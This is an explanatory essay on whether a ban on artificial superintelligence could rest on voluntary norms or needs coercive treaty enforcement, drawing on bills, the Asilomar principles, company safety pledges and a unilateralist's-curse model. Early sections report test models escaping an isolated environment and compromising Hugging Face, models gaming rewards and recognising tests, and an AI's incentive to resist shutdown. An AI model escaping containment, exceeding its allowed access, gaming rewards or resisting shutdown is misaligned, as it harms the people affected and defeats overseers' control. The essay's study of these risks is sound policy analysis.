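# Enforcing a ban on dangerous AI development: coercive international measures and voluntary norms

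## What would a ban on dangerous AI prohibit, and what counts as enforcing it?

Artificial superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, is AI much more capable than humans at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to forbid attempts to build it, and in September 2026 members of the British Parliament and the US Congress introduced bills to do so. People disagree about how much compulsion such a ban would need. Some trust voluntary norms, meaning principles or pledges that actors adopt by choice and can break with no penalty beyond damage to their reputation. Others want a treaty that its parties enforce with inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, military force.

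### Why some experts fear superintelligence and others do not

The usual worry starts with a nearer milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. AI research is a cognitive task, so AGI could help to design a better successor, which would be better still at designing the next. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review the arguments that this loop, known as an intelligence explosion, could quickly take AI far past human level. They also report doubts about how fast the world would change, since even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

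Such a system would be hard to control partly because developers do not write a model's goals into it. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they reward outputs that look right, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. Good behaviour in training is also weak evidence of what a system will do elsewhere, because many different goals would produce it and frontier models can frequently tell when they are being tested. If more resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, the worry of Rendall and colleagues follows: a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could consume what people need without any ill will, and it would have an incentive to stop anyone from switching it off.

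Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. OpenAI disclosed in late July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar episodes, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that the OpenAI models were pursuing a goal the test had set. The episode is therefore good evidence of weak containment, but much weaker evidence that a model would seek power on its own.

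Sceptics of AI extinction warnings have different objections. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Big Technology considers the fear sincere but the odds unquantifiable guesswork. Other critics, described in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, think talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Only LeCun's position, if correct, removes the case for a ban. Someone who thinks the odds are unknowable may still want precautions, and someone who cares most about present harms may want different laws first.

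Estimates of the danger vary accordingly. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median answer of 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The rapid scenario has AI matching or surpassing the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, so the higher figure is more relevant to a ban on superintelligence. A 2023 poll asked AI researchers about extinction or a comparably bad outcome and got medians of 5% or 10% depending on the wording, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and helped to found modern AI, is more pessimistic. In September 2026 he called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade not unreasonable, but added that nobody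 knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These estimates cover different events over different periods, so averaging them would mean little. Still, many experts put the risk well above the level that societies accept from other technologies, while some put it at zero.

### What a ban could take hold of

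A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training run adjusts these parameters step by step to improve the model's outputs. Pre-training uses huge general datasets. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems. Both stages run on specialised chips, which frontier developers link by the thousand in data centres.

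Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, performs about 990 trillion of these operations a second. The website If Anyone Builds It, the companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the H100 as the unit of computing capacity in a draft treaty against superintelligence. A US bill of 2025, summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. One H100 at full speed would need about 3,200 years to finish a run of that size. Ten thousand would need just under four months, and longer in practice, because chips never run at full speed throughout. Work on this scale requires a building, a large supply of electricity, cooling equipment and many chips, all of which governments can count and inspect. A large share of the chips come from Taiwan.

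Algorithms are harder to control because people carry them in their heads or publish them. A better algorithm achieves the same capability with less compute, so Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run some actors could build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. They think it may be more feasible to steer AI towards forms that favour defenders than to restrict its capabilities. Recent gains also come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, so a limit that counted only pre-training would miss a growing part of the work. The draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It covers both stages.

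### Outcome, input and precursor

One way to define dangerous AI is by what it could do to people. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaigning non-profit drafted for the British Parliament, covers any AI system whose ability to neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police can cause serious damage to national security. The draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

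The American bill combines an outcome test with a comparison to human ability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. A system that only matches human performance is AGI, and a few writers already say that AGI has arrived, so the summary's wording might ban products now on sale.

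*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, raises a more basic difficulty. It argues that if a law bans whatever leads to extinction, nobody can apply the law until the damage is done, and by then nobody is left to apply it. This objection doesn't quite fit the bills, because both concern what a system *can* do, and ControlAI's would punish people who recklessly risk building such a system as well as those who succeed. But proving what a system can do is still a problem, since it is unclear how a prosecutor could show that a system could overpower an army without letting it try.

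The lawyer proposes copying nuclear arms control, which works with measurable quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or a missile payload of 500 kilograms carried over 300 kilometres. The analogy is loose, because nuclear inspectors use the plutonium figure to plan their checks, and the missile figure belongs to an export-control arrangement that is not a treaty. For AI, one option is to limit an input, most obviously training compute. Such a limit is easy to state and possible to check before anyone runs the dangerous system, but FLOP are only a proxy for danger. The lawyer expects policymakers to choose compute caps because they are measurable, and company counsel to find a way around them. Hardware and methods also change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls superintelligence a moving target and warns that a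 ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards new techniques outside the definition.

The lawyer prefers a ban based on precursor capabilities, abilities that a system would probably show before it became superintelligent, such as autonomous replication and systematic deception. ControlAI's longer and more exact list covers systems that can, without meaningful human direction, carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. ControlAI would also outlaw automated AI research, arguing that it would make superintelligence much more feasible.

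Precursors are more closely tied to the danger than FLOP are, but they are harder to measure and overlap with useful work. Under ControlAI's bill, work designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of the listed skills can count as facilitating superintelligence, and whether an improvement is material depends on what a suitable expert would conclude. A company that trains a model to test its clients' computer defences might come close to meeting that definition. The clause on automated research, by contrast, covers too little. It does not apply to work whose objectives and methods a human has approved before each material stage, so a developer might stay within the law by having an engineer sign off plans that the AI drew up.

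In practice, drafters combine these definitions. The draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It treats anyone who trains AI without authorisation and above the limits as aiming at superintelligence, whatever they say they intended. ControlAI would have courts presume a substantial risk once a developer's work has materially improved a precursor skill. Naming the outcome makes the law's purpose clear, while inputs and precursors give inspectors and courts something to act on. This seems to be the right answer to the lawyer, although people will then argue about where the limits should lie and who may change them.

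### From principle to force

Defining what a ban prohibits leaves open what happens to an actor who violates it, and proposals differ widely on this.

| Step | Consequence for an actor who refuses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Criticism | The 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 |
| Company pledge | Loss of reputation | Statements by AI companies, which MeriTalk reports, that they would pause if safeguards fell behind |
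| Domestic law | Fines, closure or prison | Up to life imprisonment under the bill by ControlAI; 20 years under the bill by Sanders and Casar |
| Treaty without penalties | Breach of a legal duty; protests from other states | A bare promise between states not to build superintelligence |
| Sanctions | Loss of trade, finance or chips | Export controls, which Sanders and Casar would use abroad |
| Sabotage | Covert damage to the project | Cyberattacks on a rival's AI programme, a possibility that Rendall and colleagues discuss |
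| Military force | Destruction of data centres | Air strikes on states that break compute limits, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, as International Business Times recalls |

The table is ordered only roughly by severity. For an individual engineer, a life sentence is far worse than an export control. Measures lower in the table do more harm by one state to another, which raises the risk of a wider conflict.

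Two distinctions apply throughout the table. The first is between binding rules and enforced ones. A state that signs a treaty without penalties is legally bound by it, even if no one will punish a breach. The second is between verification, which means checking whether others comply, and coercion. If inspectors find an illegal training run, someone still has to decide what to do about it. The two camps disagree about enforcement in the sense of imposing a penalty, or credibly threatening one, to make an actor comply. Courts and police can do this to companies inside a country. Sanctions are the mildest way to do it to a government.

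### Pause, ban and pacing

Proposals to restrain AI development differ in how far they go. A pause stops some activity for a time. In 2023 more than a thousand researchers and industry figures asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. A ban has no end date, although it may include conditions for lifting it. A later appeal by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others sought a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of an American bill to stop the construction of AI data centres, quotes both appeals. Pacing, which is milder than either a pause or a ban, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without prohibiting it.

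Proposals often combine a ban with a pause. Sanders and Casar, for example, want to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Reports of public or expert support can also blur the difference. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. That majority includes anyone who wants slightly slower progress as well as anyone who wants a total halt, so it does not measure support for a ban, let alone one enforced by military force.

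### Why one country's ban is not enough

Neither bill is likely to pass. British bills of this type very rarely become law, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes, and the American one faces long odds in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Even if both passed, ControlAI's bill would cover only people who act in the United Kingdom or direct work there, and it expressly exempts activity that takes place wholly abroad. Systems built abroad could still endanger Britain. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the bill, argued in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent system would threaten the country that built it as much as the rest of the world. If the system could copy itself over the internet, building it in a foreign data centre would be no safer for Britain than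 building it in London.

The number of developers makes this worse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They invoke what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When many actors can each take a risky step alone and they judge the risk differently, the least cautious one decides for everyone. A country that bans superintelligence removes only its own developers from that group. This may delay superintelligence, particularly if the country is the United States, but developers elsewhere remain free to continue. Opponents of the American bill stress the prospect that China would do so.

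For much the same reason, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said they would support a pause or slowdown if other countries joined in, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders answers the objection about China by proposing a treaty, on the model of Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. ControlAI's bill would likewise require the British government to seek a worldwide prohibition, with inspection, enforcement and measures to "induce" states outside the agreement to join it. The bill doesn't specify those measures, which could range from aid to sanctions.

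## Can voluntary principles restrain those who do not share them?

A worldwide ban would have to cover developers who reject it. Supporters of voluntary norms hope to persuade at least some of them. One of the earliest and most influential attempts is the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, a list of 23 short statements about how people should develop AI.

### How the Asilomar AI Principles came about

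The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, drew up the principles with more than a hundred invited researchers, executives and scholars, who met in January 2017 at the Asilomar conference grounds in California. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), staff condensed existing reports into a draft list and surveyed the attendees before the meeting. Small groups then reworked the list on site, sometimes producing several versions of one principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. At least 90% of participants backed each of the 23 statements on the final list. Patrick Lin, an ethicist who attended, called it standard-setting in a field with "no cohesive identity", according to Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*.

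The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who now run OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 5,720 signatures, about 1,800 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories include Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Yoshua Bengio. Yann LeCun, who does not fear extinction from AI, also signed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later proposed air strikes to enforce limits on compute. Since LeCun and Yudkowsky could both sign the principles, the text could not settle whether anyone should build superintelligence.

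California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles on 30 August 2018, with no votes against. Its resolution named them as guiding values and created no duties. The Future of Life Institute's announcement celebrating the endorsement, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), states that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". A nearly identical resolution came before the legislature in 2023. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) records no organisation registering support or opposition, perhaps because the resolution would have had so little effect. The last step listed in the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) is a referral to another committee that August.

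The backers that the institute named in 2018 include research leaders at Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI, but their signatures do not commit their employers. The institute named no national government, armed force or Chinese company. China has its own list, the Beijing AI Principles. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, find it similar to the others except that "harmony" replaces "human rights".

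### The six principles that bear on a ban

Under Principle 5, on race avoidance, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. The principle does not specify those standards or include a commitment to stop racing. Two companies could compete at full speed and both comply, as long as each met the standards it had set for itself.

Principle 18 is titled "AI Arms Race" but covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so a contest to build superintelligence falls outside it. It also does not specify who should hold back first. Two months after the conference, the Future of Life Institute (2017) was still asking readers whether such a race was inevitable and how anyone could prevent it. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed the principles, thought the world's militaries were already in one.

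Principle 19, on capability caution, concerns belief more than conduct. It calls for avoiding strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since experts disagree. Two signers, both computer scientists, read it differently. Roman Yampolskiy took it as a reason to prepare for the most capable AI possible. Dan Weld agreed with the wording but disliked what he saw as its hint that superhuman AI was close, which he thought distracted from job losses and terrorism.

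Under Principle 21, developers must plan for risks and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact. It is unclear whose estimate of that impact counts, so a developer who shares LeCun's view can satisfy the principle by doing almost nothing.

Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI that improves or copies itself in a way that could lead to rapid growth. This is the closest the list comes to a rule about an intelligence explosion. It does not specify what the measures are, who checks them or what happens if none is good enough. ControlAI's bill, by contrast, would outlaw most automated AI research.

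Principle 23 is the only one of the six to mention superintelligence. It allows people to build superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ideals and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization". This condition concerns motive, and most developers would claim to meet it. The institute has since gone further by publishing the 2025 appeal for a prohibition, which has more than 106,000 signatures.

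### The argument from those who do not share the principles

Vague wording is a fault that better drafting could cure. A more basic objection would apply even to perfectly drafted principles:

1. Any one capable actor could bring about the danger alone.
2. Voluntary principles restrain only the actors who accept them.
3. Some capable actors do not accept them.
4. Therefore, voluntary principles alone cannot remove the danger.

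The argument is valid as long as "capable" means the same thing in premises 1 and 3. Someone who rejects every principle but owns only one graphics card does not make premise 3 true today. The 2020 count of 72 AGI projects probably also overstates the problem, since few of them could have paid for a frontier training run. But more actors are likely to become capable as algorithms improve and powerful hardware becomes common.

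**Premise 1** draws support from the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, set out as a simple model. Suppose that N actors could each launch a project whose true value to the common good is V. Nobody knows V. Each actor sees V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the total is above zero. If the project is harmful, V is negative, and a given actor launches it by mistake with probability

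p = 1 − F(−V),

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one actor goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V is −1, so that the harm is about as large as a typical error. A lone actor then launches the project 16% of the time. The probability that at least one actor launches it is about 50% with four actors, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty.

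Although nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards optimism, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. The danger would have remained even if everyone had accepted the Asilomar list, because a developer who overrated the benefits of superintelligence could build it in sincere service of all humanity and so keep to the letter of Principle 23.

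Real developers differ from the model in two ways. They read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so ten companies may make only a few independent judgements, which lowers the chance that at least one goes ahead. They also expect private rewards, which raise that chance. If going ahead brings each actor a gain worth half a standard deviation, the probability for four actors rises from about 50% to 77%. The exact figures mean little for AI, because nobody can measure V, but private rewards raise the probability whatever the value of V.

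One objection is that unilateral action has often been good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman among others, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that a habit of deferring to the group might not have improved history. Yet Schindler's defiance could not have ended the world if he had been wrong. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) offers a better way to sort the cases, by pointing out that institutions already limit the curse in many fields. Drug trials catch an overconfident chemist's mistakes, so the chemist can safely keep working on a doubtful molecule. The curse is most serious where such a filter is missing, which Armstrong thinks is likely for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. He put future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three groups. Premise 1 therefore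 looks sound for superintelligence, if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear and nobody else could contain it.

Bostrom and colleagues also propose remedies, all of which rest on **premise 2**. Actors could take a majority vote. They could demand a higher estimated value before acting, on the assumption that they are probably the most optimistic member of the group. They could also leave the choice to the tallest member, which does surprisingly well in the model because only one person's errors then matter. But a remedy lifts the curse, as the paper defines it, only if everyone follows it. In one of the paper's examples, four of five nations agree to vote on a scheme to cool the planet, while the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. The paper discusses whether the four should let the fifth vote. Excluding the fifth nation may be fair, but it wouldn't stop that nation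 from going ahead. Obeying national laws doesn't solve the problem either, since the most permissive nation then decides for the rest.

Even so, premise 2 is too strong. Lawyers use the term soft law for norms, codes and standards that lack legal force, and Wallach and colleagues include in it insurers' conditions for cover and journals' ethical rules for publication. These can constrain people who reject the underlying principle. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some thought useful to makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for content open to misuse. A biologist who thought the screening foolish still had to pass it to publish in those journals. The premise should therefore be that voluntary principles restrain only actors who accept them *or who depend on others who do*. That includes many start-ups, which need insurers, investors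 and cloud providers, but a secret state programme with its own money and chips depends on very few outsiders, and this kind of actor most worries supporters of an enforced ban.

The clearest evidence for **Premise 3** is the Trump administration's announcement that it seeks "global AI dominance", which is hard to reconcile with a principle against developing superintelligence for one state. The evidence about China is weaker. Its absence from the Asilomar list does not show that it rejects the list's content, and Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Companies may be no easier to persuade than states. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, doubted that scientific and ethical consensus would be enough to make capable firms put safety first, given the rewards for arriving first. A firm can also accept a principle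 and then break it under pressure, so counting signatures overstates how many actors a norm restrains.

With premise 2 amended, the argument succeeds, but it proves only that voluntary principles are insufficient, not that they are useless. It also applies to a treaty without enforcement, which binds only the states that join it. A non-party is in the same position as a company that never signed the Asilomar list. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, considers voluntary restraint unstable when the winner takes all, and is nearly as pessimistic about treaties, since developers could hide their training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is meant to deter even actors who sincerely believe that superintelligence would do good, with limited military action as a last resort.

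### What norms could still achieve

Voluntary principles might reduce a danger even if they cannot remove it. In the model above, persuading six of ten actors to abstain cuts the probability of a mistaken launch from 82% to about 50%, if the six are a random selection. They probably would not be, because principles appeal most to people who are already cautious. If the six who sign are those with the lowest estimates, the probability doesn't change, because the most optimistic actor is still free to act. A norm is therefore most useful when it changes the minds of enthusiasts or leads to measures that bind them.

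Voluntary principles can lead to law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no binding force when the United Nations adopted it in 1948, and Wallach and colleagues cite it to show how states can try out a commitment before they formalise it. They would prefer a treaty on AI but think the world cannot wait for one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys the main international instruments and finds only one treaty so far, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have signed it. But its obligations are framed as principles for each country to put into effect, and governments have some choice over how to treat private companies. The other instruments are soft law, including the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and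 Development, which have 47 adherents. The move from norm to law took decades for human rights. If it takes as long for AI and superintelligence arrives soon, the law may come too late.

Soft law also gives rivals something to agree on while they still distrust each other. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A year later in New Delhi, more than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed another declaration. This shows that the two governments can endorse the same text, but not that either would give up anything for it. Wallach and colleagues find that earlier forums such as the Partnership on AI, in which leading companies have the most say, have produced little beyond verbal support for international governance.

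Agreement among scientists may matter more, because frontier AI still depends on people with rare skills who can refuse to do certain work. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy favour making scientists proud of safe design and ashamed of dangerous research. They suspect that an outright ban could backfire by making the forbidden work more attractive. An encouraging precedent is from 1974, when biologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they could meet, also at Asilomar, to agree on guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues describe a less encouraging case. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and vowed to tell no one. He kept silent only until war broke out and he began to fear that Germany was working on a bomb. He then confided in colleagues, which set the British atomic bomb project in motion. He later concluded that he had overestimated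 the German threat.

Some actors who care nothing for a principle may still follow it out of self-interest. Rendall and colleagues describe a "flipside" to the unilateralist's curse, in which one state learns how to keep superintelligence under control and publishes the method. Other states then have good reason to copy it, since no government wants to lose control of its own AI. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This approach depends on someone finding a method that adds so little expense and delay that even a developer in a hurry would use it. A later and separate list, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, also addresses motives, recommending that governments combine limits on dangerous capabilities with efforts to reduce the incentives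 to acquire them.

Voluntary norms may matter most to people who want coercive enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, a voluntary text from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, calls for international agreements with enforcement mechanisms and would make access to global markets depend on passing an international audit. Such sanctions look less like one bloc's attempt to hold back a competitor if scientists from both sides asked for them first. Using force requires even more agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects world leaders to act against rogue projects "once" they understand the threat. Governments can coerce a developer without its consent, but they must first be convinced that the danger is real, because a president who thinks it imaginary will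 not risk a war to prevent it.

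## Have voluntary commitments on AI held so far?

The open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause had little visible effect. No leading developer announced a pause, and Elon Musk, a prominent signatory, launched a new competitor, xAI, less than four months later. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one, but no government did. Because the laboratories had promised nothing, their response to this outside appeal is little evidence of whether they keep pledges. Companies began to make promises of their own that summer.

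### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to label AI-generated media, and to protect model weights (a model's parameters). The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

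Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

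The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies closest to building dangerous systems had the better record. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

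Companies did best on labelling AI-generated media, averaging 92%. Those that made no audio or images passed automatically, but the eight that did make them still averaged 84%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but the company scores they report fit the lower one.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Weak security matters here because anyone who steals a frontier model's weights gets its capabilities without having made any commitments. Companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

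These scores measure published evidence, which can understate what companies do. Only one of the eight commitments obliged them to publish anything. A company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. Companies may therefore have sound practices in some areas where they scored zero. Other zeros may occur because the pledge doesn't suit the company's business, since several signatories develop few models of their own.

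Published evidence can also overstate compliance. Wang and colleagues scored companies on evidence the companies had written themselves, and gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta's work with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government consortium, whether or not they shared anything about risks there.

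The scores also don't measure how much the pledge changed companies' behaviour. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to attract customers. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's business already suited the commitments. A company could also keep all eight promises without giving up a model it wanted to build, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that companies will honour a promise to stop development.

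### Seoul and the spread of safety frameworks

Companies made such a promise in May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen signed at first and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a written plan for identifying and managing severe risks, before the next summit in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

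Many signatories missed the deadline by a wide margin. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, counted twelve companies with frameworks of this kind in early 2026, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still lacked one, though this was the easiest part of what they had promised.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. The table shows some of their grades beside the list of Seoul signatories.

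| Company | Signed at Seoul | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | C | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | Yes | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F | F |

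Whether a company signed is a poor predictor of its grade. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, have the same overall grade, and neither has published a framework. Mistral, a French company that signed, came last. xAI has a framework, but the reviewers found nothing in it linking a breached threshold to a release decision. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute also graded in December 2025, four have since dropped, three have stayed level and only Meta has improved.

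The institute is not a neutral judge, because it published both the 2023 letter and the 2025 appeal for a prohibition. A D+ for existential safety reflects the reviewers' opinion of what would be adequate, and a company can earn one without breaking any promise. The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. This finding depends less on opinion, because anyone can compare successive versions of the companies' documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the index that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

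Still, the frameworks have changed how companies work. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to Anthropic (2026). To comply with its rules, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Some other companies have built similar classifiers for biological weapons. The leading laboratories now routinely test for dangerous capabilities, which the White House and Seoul pledges both encouraged.

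Some voluntary commitments have become law. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic credits its own policy and has an interest in doing so, but Williams and Freund also describe the company frameworks as a foundation for these rules. The move from norm to law took less than three years, compared with decades for human rights.

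The duty to have a plan and disclose it is the commitment that moved most clearly into law. A developer can fulfil that duty without promising to stop. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, which leaves it freer to rewrite its voluntary policy. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary, cites this arrangement as a sign that companies could satisfy a legal reporting rule with one document and do their real planning in another.

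### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, the company had to have matching safeguards in place. The first version, which PC Gamer quotes, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities advanced faster than the company's ability to comply. For supporters of voluntary norms, this was the best example available, because a leading developer had publicly promised to stop.

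The promise was conditional from the start. In the first version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. Williams and Freund point out that the second version, of October 2024, widened this exception considerably by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote. Many readers took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

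On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise altogether, mainly because the risk depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reports.

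Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, since that would require expensive safeguards or a pause. And some of the safeguards it might need later, such as protecting weights against the most capable state hackers, were more than any single company could achieve alone.

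The argument about competitors supports rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund observe that if Anthropic is right that a lone pause is futile or harmful, it ought to press harder for regulation than it had. But a treaty would have the same problem with thresholds as voluntary commitments. Inspectors would face the same inconclusive tests, and a developer threatened with closure would have more reason to hide a result than one that had only made a promise.

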